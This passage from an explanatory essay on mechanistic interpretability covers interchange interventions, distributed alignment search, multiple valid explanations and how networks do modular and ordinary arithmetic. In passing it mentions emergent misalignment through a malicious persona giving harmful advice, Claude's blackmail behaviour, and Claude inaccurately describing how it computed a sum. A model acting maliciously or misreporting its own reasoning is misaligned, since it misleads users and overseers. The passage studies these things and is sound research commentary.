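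An interchange intervention tests that claim. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activations in the group. They then run it on a base input, overwrite the group's activations with the recorded values, and let the rest of the network run. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. After the swap, the high-level model predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. If the group carried only y, the network would output 1 + 5 + 3 = 9. If it carried the whole sum, the output would be 15. Without the swap, the network outputs 6 for the base in all three cases, so the researcher can't distinguish them from ordinary inputs and outputs alone.

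A single swap is weak evidence, however. Each number in this source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so a group that carried y + z would also give 12. The source (2, 4, 7) removes the coincidence:

| What the group carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
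| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

Researchers therefore repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the high-level model predicts. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the measure equals ordinary task accuracy.

The general requirement for an exact abstraction is

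τ(L(x, i)) = H(τ(x), τ(i))

Here L(x, i) is the state of the network on input x after intervention i, H is the high-level model, and τ is the map. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the high-level model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also represent plain behaviour as a causal model, with only two variables, an input and an output. Every network that does the task satisfies that model, so a hypothesis describes the mechanism only if it adds a variable between the input and the output.

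### Matching outputs and matching steps

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation can fit a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

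An explanation can have the first virtue without the second. Suppose a network returns the larger of two positive numbers, and somebody explains that it decides which number is larger and then copies that number. The explanation gets every output right. But a network can find the larger number without ever choosing between them, by computing

½(x + y + |x − y|)

If the base is (1, 4) and the source is (5, 3), the first number is larger in the source. The explanation therefore predicts that swapping the source's decision into the base will make the network copy the base's first number and output 1. The nearest thing to a decision in this network is the difference |x − y|, which is 2 for the source. Swapping it in gives ½(1 + 4 + 2) = 3.5, so the explanation is wrong about the network's steps even though it describes the behaviour correctly.

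Large networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Measuring it requires deciding how to compare two outputs, which interventions to include, and how to combine the results. Interchange intervention accuracy scores each comparison by whether the outputs match exactly, then averages the scores. If 5% of the test prompts were about weapons, a persona model could fail on all of them and still score 0.95. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues suggest that for safety, some kinds of input may require perfect faithfulness while others matter less.

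Researchers also have to compare the score with chance. In a task with two possible answers, guessing gives about 0.50, so 0.60 is poor. When many swaps insert a value the variable already had, the high-level model predicts no change for those swaps, so even a group of activations with no influence on the output will often seem to pass.

### Finding the part that carries a variable

Early studies assigned each high-level variable to its own set of units. This fails when the network spreads a variable across several units that also carry other things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units each hold a mixture of the inputs:

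h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose p is false and q is true in the base input, and both are true in the source input. Swapping p should change the answer to "true". But if we replace h₁ with its value from the source, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers "false". A researcher who looked only at single units would conclude that nothing in the network carries p.

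That conclusion would be wrong because the two formulas only rotate the point (p, q) by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back, the first coordinate is p and the second is q. Swapping the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives a total of 1.88, and the network answers "true", as predicted. The network represents p along a direction that doesn't line up with either unit.

Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds such rotations automatically. If R is the rotation, the activations after a swap are

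h′ = R⁻¹(m · Rh_source + (1 − m) · Rh_base)

where m is 1 for the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable and 0 for the others. The search begins with an arbitrary rotation, performs many swaps, and compares the network's outputs with the high-level model's predictions. An algorithm then adjusts R to bring the outputs closer to the predictions. It doesn't change the network or the high-level model. Researchers must choose in advance which layer to search and how many coordinates to give each variable, although a later version of the method, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the number of coordinates. Coordinates that the hypothesis doesn't need go into what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as an extra subspace for irrelevant activity.

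Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the search on a small network that had learned to compare two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. One high-level model checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and then compares the two results. With the best rotation of the first layer, it scored 1.00. The best assignment of whole units found by searching scored 0.60, and a version of the learned rotation restricted to whole units scored 0.73. A rival high-level model, which copies the first object and leaves the rest to the final step, scored about 0.50. Both high-level models answer every question correctly, so only the swaps could show that the rival doesn't describe this network.

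A perfect score can still be misleading. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in one word, such as "someone in a taxi" and "someone in a car". The high-level model had one variable for whether the sentences contained a negation and another for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second. It scored 1.00 in BERT's ninth layer, so BERT seemed to represent entailment there.

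The researchers then tried to split the entailment subspace into smaller parts. It divided almost perfectly, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98, into one part for each word. At that layer the network was storing "taxi" and "car" separately. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, which is why the entailment variable passed. In the network that compared pairs, the subspace for "the left pair matches" did not split. A high score therefore shows that the subspace carries enough information to determine the variable's value, but the network may not yet have computed that value.

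### Many explanations of one small network

Swaps can rule out explanations that fit all the outputs, but sometimes more than one remains. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many were left. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit.

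They first looked for circuits that still did the task perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that matched the activations. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and using swaps to look for it in the network. There are many ways to compute "exclusive or". One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is. The researchers listed 56 suitable formulas and tested two of them on this network. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, including some for each algorithm.

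When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

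These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues class two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network could contain several working copies of an algorithm, and then a description of each copy would be true. The task also has few inputs that could expose a wrong explanation. Apart from random noise, "exclusive or" has only four inputs and so only 16 pairs of base and source. An explanation of a language model can be tested on vastly more inputs, though the model also has vastly more places to search for candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues concede that the problem might disappear in large models, and ask anyone who thinks so to demonstrate it.

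The finding that two different algorithms both passed is harder to explain away. This is roughly the reverse of multiple realisation, since several higher-level accounts fit one mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network has a single idealised explanation in terms of the structures it has learned. The result doesn't refute them, because there could be one true account that current tests fail to pick out. Choosing the simplest candidate would not settle which account is true. Méloux and colleagues ask why we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it involves one more unit.

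They also consider whether an explanation must be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which use different basic quantities and make identical predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict and control a network could likewise accept several explanations. That is less satisfactory for a reader who wants to know whether a behavioural account describes the network's actual steps, since two accounts with different steps can both pass the test.

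### Maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. The map could recode the activations in any reversible way, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test empty. If a network and an algorithm both solve a task, some map aligns them perfectly, whatever steps the network really uses. The proof needs five assumptions:

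1. The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
2. Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable for current networks, although they acknowledge that the second and third sometimes fail.

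An unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can have a separate entry for each input. It can also have an entry for every swap, listing activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. A network that first computes x + y could then pass as one that first computes y + z, because the map would supply the step that the researcher claims to have found in the network.

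The experiments suggest that this worry also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used small reversible neural networks as maps. Their test sentences included "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm identifies the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose one. Of the language models they tested, only those with at least 160 million parameters had learned the task. Yet the maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size before training, when the parameters were still random. On the task of comparing two pairs, they reached over 80% on an untrained network. An untrained network has not learned any method for the task, so these scores must come mostly from the map.

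More flexible maps also changed the conclusions about trained networks. In the network that compared pairs, tests with rotations had found the two comparisons in the first layer but not in the third, which suggested that the network no longer used them there. With the flexible maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer.

Rotations were much better evidence. As the largest language model learned the names task, the accuracy of the best rotation rose with the model's own performance and approached 100% only after full training. Sutter and colleagues can't justify their intuition that this shows the model encodes the variable along directions. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so even they may add something that isn't in the model.

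Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a hint of this in 2023. When they searched for rotations in untrained networks, the score stayed at chance in small networks but rose when they made the hidden layer far larger than the input, because a large random network contains more accidental structure that a search can find. Language models have large layers, so restricting the map to rotations is not a sufficient safeguard.

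Philosophers have long discussed arguments that almost any object carries out almost any computation, if "carries out" is defined loosely enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reads the theorem as an even stronger argument of this kind. It replies that a good translation gives us a usable guide to controlling the network, often in concepts people find intuitive, whereas some translations the theorem guarantees can't even be learned. In one such case from Sutter and colleagues' results, the hypothesis that the network copies the first object scored near 50% even with flexible maps, although a perfect map should exist. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on what a particular search can learn, and a more powerful search might succeed.

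### Three explanations of a pronoun

Ordinary rotations can also find more mechanisms than researchers expected, as Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, discovered. Their prompts introduce a technician who goes by "they", then mention a customer who goes by "she", and finally leave a blank for the technician's pronoun. People almost never get this wrong, but one extra sentence about another person had lowered language models' accuracy by 34% in earlier work. That work had studied only behaviour, and it left three explanations open. Trinley and colleagues turned each into a high-level causal model:

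- **Group binding:** the model retrieves the pronoun that the text attached to the technician, and answers "they".
- **Recency:** it repeats the latest pronoun, and answers "she".
- **Stereotype:** it uses the pronoun that it associates with technicians in general, and answers "he".

They searched six language models for all three mechanisms and found every one in every model. The best interchange intervention accuracies ranged from 0.60 to 1.00. In Google's Gemma 9B, group binding and recency both scored 1.00 and stereotype scored 0.90. If a high score were enough to show how the model chooses its pronouns, three rival explanations would all be right. One reason for the high scores is that the test set included prompts on which two mechanisms predict the same pronoun, so a subspace for one could raise the other's score.

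Trinley and colleagues tested each learned rotation on data designed to isolate the other mechanisms, to see whether the subspaces were distinct. The recency rotation differed from the others. In Gemma 9B, it scored 0.99 on one dataset but 0.12 and 0.00 on the other two. The group-binding and stereotype rotations tended to do well or badly on the same data, which suggests that they corresponded to much the same part of the network.

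A different method, disabling attention heads, also supported this reading. The researchers identified heads that seemed to copy an occupation together with its pronoun, which both group binding and stereotype require. Disabling 11 of these heads in a small model, OLMo 1B, reduced its accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, while disabling 11 randomly chosen heads reduced it by only 0.07. In Qwen 7B, disabling a single head that copied the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, apparently because recency had been overriding the correct answer.

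The researchers then combined the three mechanisms in a weighted formula and compared its probabilities for "he", "she" and "they" with those of ten models. The similarity was between 0.915 and 0.995. This measures how alike the two sets of probabilities are, not how many pronouns the formula gets right, although the researchers describe it in their abstract as predicting 91–99.5% of the models' behaviour. High similarity was also easy to achieve, since a formula with group binding alone scored between 0.70 and 0.98.

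Leaving group binding out made little difference. In Gemma 9B, where group binding had passed the swap test perfectly, the similarity fell only from 0.958 to 0.957, and in OLMo 13B it rose from 0.953 to 0.975. A mechanism can therefore pass the swap test and still add little to an account of which pronoun the model chooses. The comparison is rough because Trinley and colleagues fitted the formula to outputs produced by swapping whole sets of activations, not just the learned subspaces.

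According to Méloux and colleagues, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had raised the related concern in 2023 that an intervention may activate a "dormant pathway", which could influence the output but normally doesn't. Defenders of distributed alignment search answered that the resulting explanation still lets researchers predict and manipulate the network. That is a good defence if the aim is to control a model's pronouns, but it doesn't help somebody who wants to know why the model said "she" when nobody was intervening.

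### Making the test harder to pass

Several restrictions make a high score more informative. The most important is to limit the map before looking at the results, and for an independent reason. Sutter and colleagues recommend rotations when there is reason to think the network encodes the variable along directions. Without such a reason, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled rule for doing so. Researchers who trained small networks to read information out of activations had faced the same problem earlier and never settled it.

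The map should also work on inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. A codebook would fail this test because it has no entries for the new names, but a map that has found a real step in the network should still work. Geiger, Wu and colleagues scored the pairs task on the same swaps that they used to train the rotation, so their scores don't show whether the map works on new inputs.

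The search should fail when a network doesn't contain the proposed mechanism. To check this, researchers can run it with the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network and on a network that can't do the task. They can also run it with rival high-level models that give the same outputs. If all of these score 0.95, a score of 0.97 for the favoured explanation is very little evidence for it. If several mechanisms pass, testing each one's subspace on the others' data can show whether the mechanisms are separate, as it did for pronouns.

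All these restrictions can make the test miss a real mechanism. If a network encodes a variable in some complicated way, rotations will miss it, so a low score with rotations doesn't prove that the step is absent. But with a more permissive map, the test may find a mechanism that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

A fair test also leaves some questions open. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one map can connect a given network to a given high-level model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve an abstraction, but it takes the correct abstraction as given. Researchers also cannot test explanations that nobody has thought of. Trinley and colleagues allow that some other single mechanism might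 account for the pronouns just as well as their mixture does.

Researchers could test the persona explanation of emergent misalignment in the same way. Its high-level model would have a variable M for whether the character is malicious, and the answer would depend on M and the user's question. The source could be a run in which the model discusses world government as a villain, and the base could be an ordinary reply to the woman who has had enough of her husband. Replacing the part of the base run thought to carry M with the same part from the source run should produce malicious advice about marriage. If the reply turned to world government, that part would also be carrying the topic. If the advice stayed harmless, either the part would not carry M or the model would not use it there.

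Swapping would be a more specific test than steering with the "toxic persona" feature. Steering may push the feature beyond any value it takes in normal use, whereas a swap inserts a value that the network produced on another prompt. The high-level model also predicts what the swap should change and what should stay the same. Even if the swaps worked on every topic, researchers would need to try splitting the part further, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues did with "taxi" and "car". The part might carry malice itself, or it might carry several separate facts about the conversation from which later layers work out how a malicious character would reply.

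## Recognising when pattern matching and an internal algorithm are rivals

A sceptic may say that a language model solves a problem only by matching patterns in its training data. An interpretability researcher may then find an algorithm inside the network that solves the same kind of problem. Whether this refutes the sceptic depends on what the sceptic means by "matching patterns", because people use the phrase for different claims.

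### What "only matching patterns" can mean

Calling a behaviour "pattern matching" may be a claim that it originated in the model's training data. The explanation that traces Claude's blackmail to science fiction is an example. Finding an algorithm can't refute such a claim, because the algorithm also formed during training, much as a child can learn to do long division from worked examples.

A more specific claim, the lookup claim, is that the model stores examples and answers a question by retrieving one that matches. In 1981, Ned Block imagined the extreme case, a machine philosophers call Blockhead, which seems intelligent but finds every reply in an enormous table.

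The phrase can also mean that the model relies on shallow statistics, such as how often one word follows another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of an n-gram model, which counts sequences of n words. If "dog" follows "The best pet is a" more often than "cat" does in its data, the model predicts "dog". It can continue a long text it has never seen, so it does more than retrieve stored texts, but its only information about pets is these counts.

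The claim that a network uses lookup or shallow statistics is about how it processes an input, even when the only evidence comes from outputs. It therefore competes with the claim that the network runs an internal algorithm, but only if lookup or statistics is supposed to account for the whole computation. A lookup can also be one step in an algorithm, as when somebody adding 36 and 59 on paper remembers that 6 and 9 make 15, then carries the 1.

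Addition modulo p, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p, is a good test case. On a 12-hour clock, a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. In the complete table of sums modulo p, each first number appears exactly once with every possible answer, so knowing only one number doesn't help predict the sum. Counting which answers go with which number therefore doesn't help with new questions. A lookup table doesn't help either if researchers keep those questions out of the training data.

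### Memorisation followed by generalisation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of experiment in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no digits to work with. They trained it on a random part of the table and tested it on the rest, and they compare filling in the missing entries to solving a Sudoku puzzle.

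In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division. It answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 and needed close to a million to do equally well on the other half. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

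A lookup claim fits this network well after 10,000 steps but not at the end, when it correctly answered questions left out of its training data. For one complicated operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks never generalised within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. Power and colleagues concluded that these networks had effectively just memorised their training data. So the lookup claim can be true of a finished network, and testing the network on unseen questions is an easy way to check. But such a test can't identify the method used by a network that does generalise.

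### Adding by rotation

A year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out a network's method from its parameters. The network, a one-layer transformer, had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that it turns the numbers into angles and adds the angles.

A 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn and another 90°, and 90° is the position of 3. The network stores an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry:

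cos(210° + 240°) = cos 210° × cos 240° − sin 210° × sin 240° = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(210° + 240°) = sin 210° × cos 240° + cos 210° × sin 240° = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 belong to 90°. The network then gives every candidate answer c a score, which is highest when the angle of c matches the angle of the sum:

score(c) = cos(450° − 30° × c)

The score is 1 for c = 3, but the neighbouring answers 2 and 4 also score 0.87. With 113 hours on the clock, neighbours are only about 3° apart and score 0.998, so a little noise could lead to the wrong answer. The network gets round this by using several clocks on which each hour turns the hand by a different amount, and adding up their scores. Suppose our 12-hour example has a second clock with 150° per hour:

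| Candidate answer to 7 + 8 | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's score is now 1 higher than the next-highest score, instead of 0.13 higher. Nanda and colleagues' network used five such clocks, which they call key frequencies. If wₖ is the angle per hour on clock k, the score of c is roughly a weighted sum of cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) over the five clocks. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

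A good fit might still be a coincidence, so the researchers also removed parts of the computation. They measured the loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, but removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also found ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and deleting them made the network do worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas left the accuracy unchanged.

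These results are hard to reconcile with lookup. If the model were using a table of memorised sums, it should not depend especially on five frequencies, so removing those five should do little damage to its performance and removing all the others should ruin it.

Nanda and colleagues used the same reasoning to follow the network through training, repeatedly measuring how well it did on the training questions without the five frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, it improved even without them, so it was memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, it got worse without them, although its ordinary performance on the training questions stayed the same, so it was switching from memorised answers to rotation. Performance on unseen questions jumped only after that, as weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training, removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality*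 (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the rotation.

For thousands of training passes, the network contained both a partial lookup table and a developing rotation algorithm, so an explanation that cited only one of them would have been false. Its answers to the training questions stayed correct throughout, so someone who saw only those answers would not have noticed the mechanism changing.

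### Clocks, pizzas and a dispute about counting algorithms

Later work showed that rotation is not the only way to get these sums right. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. They concluded that some of the networks used Nanda and colleagues' "clock" algorithm and others used a new one, which they named "pizza". Both kinds of network answered every question correctly.

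The pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their average lies at 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, but their average lies at 45°, exactly opposite. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its average on the same line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network has to work out which line the average is closest to, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

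The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The formulas for the scores show the difference, with w as the angle per hour:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is 0.97 for 7 and 8, and 0 for 1 and 7. Zhong and colleagues looked for it in a network whose attention heads gave every token equal weight. When they isolated one of the network's circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network answered only 32.8% of the questions correctly with one circle but 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

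The two kinds of network give the same answers but with different probabilities. A pizza network is less confident about pairs that are nearly opposite, so someone who could see its probabilities would have a clue to its algorithm without looking inside.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that there are two algorithms. They analysed all the neurons with the same frequency as a group, rather than one at a time, and found the same filled disc in a "clock" network published by Zhong and colleagues as in a pizza network. The two designs were also almost indistinguishable across hundreds of newly trained networks. The researchers conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

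*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes clock and pizza more broadly, as two versions of one abstract algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group. But the groups have no sharp boundaries, because a prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors.

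The number of algorithms therefore depends partly on how abstractly we describe them, as in other cases where several accounts fit one network. The dispute doesn't support the sceptic, because neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm is a lookup table or a set of word counts. A better reason for caution is that many trained networks don't arrange the numbers in circles. Only about a third of the one-layer networks in Zhong and colleagues' main experiments had circular structure, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a "robust empirical regularity" of research on modular addition. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study.

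Failing to find an algorithm is weak evidence of pattern matching, as research on multiplication shows. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but earlier analyses found all the frequencies mixed together instead of a few. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this happened because the analyses used a mathematical tool designed for addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3: 3² leaves a remainder of 2, 3³ leaves 6 and 3⁵ leaves 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 3⁵, which leaves 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, a few clear frequencies appeared, and they found that the network was multiplying by adding exponents. Power and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that modular addition and multiplication are equivalent for a network that sees only arbitrary symbols.

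### Arithmetic in language models

Researchers disagree about how language models do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama 3 8B, and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

The running example is the prompt "226 − 68 =". One neuron in Llama is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single pattern picks out the correct answer, 158, but many of them raise its score a little. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce most correct answers, and an automated procedure matched 91% of these neurons to a pattern. Disabling all the neurons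 for one pattern lowered accuracy on prompts with that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, partly from the same models. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number as a point on a helix. The helix combines a straight line, which represents the number's size, with four circles, on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers being added to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

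To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with a different first number, then replaced the model's activations for that number with helix values for the original one. This restored the original answer almost as well as inserting the original activations did. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, which they suspect works like Nanda and colleagues' clock. They allow that it may be only one of several methods the models use.

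Anthropic researchers found evidence of parallel methods in 2025, when they traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One method estimates that the answer is about 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found that small networks trained only on ordinary addition also split up the work, processing each digit position separately and using different algorithms for different positions.

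The most recent evidence comes from questions that don't look like arithmetic. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August half a turn around the circle in which it represents the months. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 contribute to answering questions about months, days of the week and plain sums. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the work, explains that these neurons simultaneously find the sum's remainders after division by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10. The researchers could change the model's answer by steering these remainders, but only by pushing them to many times their natural size. Goodfire acknowledges that this leaves the account incomplete.

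### Why the answer for language models is mixed

Despite their different labels, all four accounts could be partial descriptions of one method. Nobody has shown that they are. Both 4 and 14 leave remainders of 0, 4 and 4 when divided by 2, 5 and 10, so Llama also needs an estimate of the sum's size. Claude combines a rough size with an exact last digit. Nikankin and colleagues' rules include ranges, which give a rough size, and remainders, such as whether a number is even. To somebody cataloguing rules, a neuron that reads Kantamneni and Tegmark's period-2 circle would look like a rule about even numbers.

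Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as an algorithm. Combining a range with a last digit works for any pair of numbers in the model's reach, which a list of stored sums could not do. The method also has some depth, because a neuron can respond to results between 150 and 180 only if the network has already done some approximate subtraction. But Nikankin and colleagues found rules that fail to apply to some of the prompts they should cover, and a well-designed algorithm would have no such gaps.

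There is also a factual disagreement about how the model reaches its answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model first represents the sum and then reads the answer from it, whereas in a bag of heuristics many rules support the answer independently. Neither study settles which account is right. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with values from their formulas, the model kept about three quarters of the performance it had with the real values. Other rules could account for the remaining quarter.

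Models may also differ. Llama 3.1 represents any whole number below 1,000 as a single token, but Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits and needs a further step to combine them. On sums of numbers below 100, Llama 3.1 8B was right 98% of the time and GPT-J 80.5%. These are fairly small models from 2024 or earlier, so we can't infer from these results how the strongest current models add.

Researchers also can't use the test that was so informative for small networks, because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and most of them probably appeared in a language model's training text. Correct answers to these sums are therefore poor evidence against lookup. The reuse of 28 neurons for months, days and sums is better evidence, since separate tables of memorised answers would not require shared neurons.

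### Whether internal findings refute mere imitation

Beckmann and Queloz argue that discoveries of this kind make it "increasingly untenable" to see language models as mere imitators, like an enormous n-gram program or a slightly more flexible Blockhead. Defenders of that view often point out that developers train models only to predict the next token. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the training objective defines what a network has to achieve but gives very little information about how it does so.

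Beckmann and Queloz regard grokking as early evidence against the imitation view. If a network learned only by storing more patterns, it should become more complicated as it improves. Networks that grok typically become simpler, because they replace many memorised examples with something more compact. Beckmann and Queloz connect this to a long philosophical tradition that takes understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected. A feature such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge connects many descriptions of one thing. A circuit can go further and bring many facts under one principle, as rotation does for all 12,769 sums modulo 113.

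Beckmann and Queloz raise the best sceptical reply themselves. Any system that learns to predict data from a complex process will develop internal quantities that correlate with the real causes of the data, because this is an efficient way to compress it. A feature that is active whenever the text mentions the bridge may be a by-product of compression, so its activity doesn't show that it is about the bridge in the way a person's concept is. They answer that a feature represents something if the network uses it to perform well, and that steering shows the bridge feature is more than a passive correlate.

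That answer is weaker for the bridge than for modular addition. Anthropic's researchers raised the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, so their result doesn't show that ordinary answers depend on it. In Nanda and colleagues' network, deleting the five frequencies, which were at their natural strength, destroyed the performance, and researchers know most of the steps from the frequencies to the answer. Even so, a sceptic who replies this way has abandoned the lookup claim, because a network that has compressed the process behind its data is not looking up examples. The sceptic is now defending a view about meaning and understanding.

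A sceptic can more safely object that the evidence is narrow. The clearest algorithm comes from a tiny network trained on fewer than 4,000 sums, repeated 40,000 times. Neither that algorithm nor the shared adding mechanism found in Llama shows how a language model answers a question about contract law. Beckmann and Queloz largely accept this. They think models contain a hierarchy of mechanisms, from memorised passages and word counts up to general circuits, and that we should ask which of them is responsible for a given task. So a sceptic who says that a model "only matches patterns" on some task may be right, but has to show it for that task. If the sceptic instead replies that rotation is itself just a pattern in the sums, the phrase is again only a claim about where the mechanism came from. That claim is true of every trained network and doesn't conflict with any algorithm.

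## Deriving the effects of prompts and of steering from one theory

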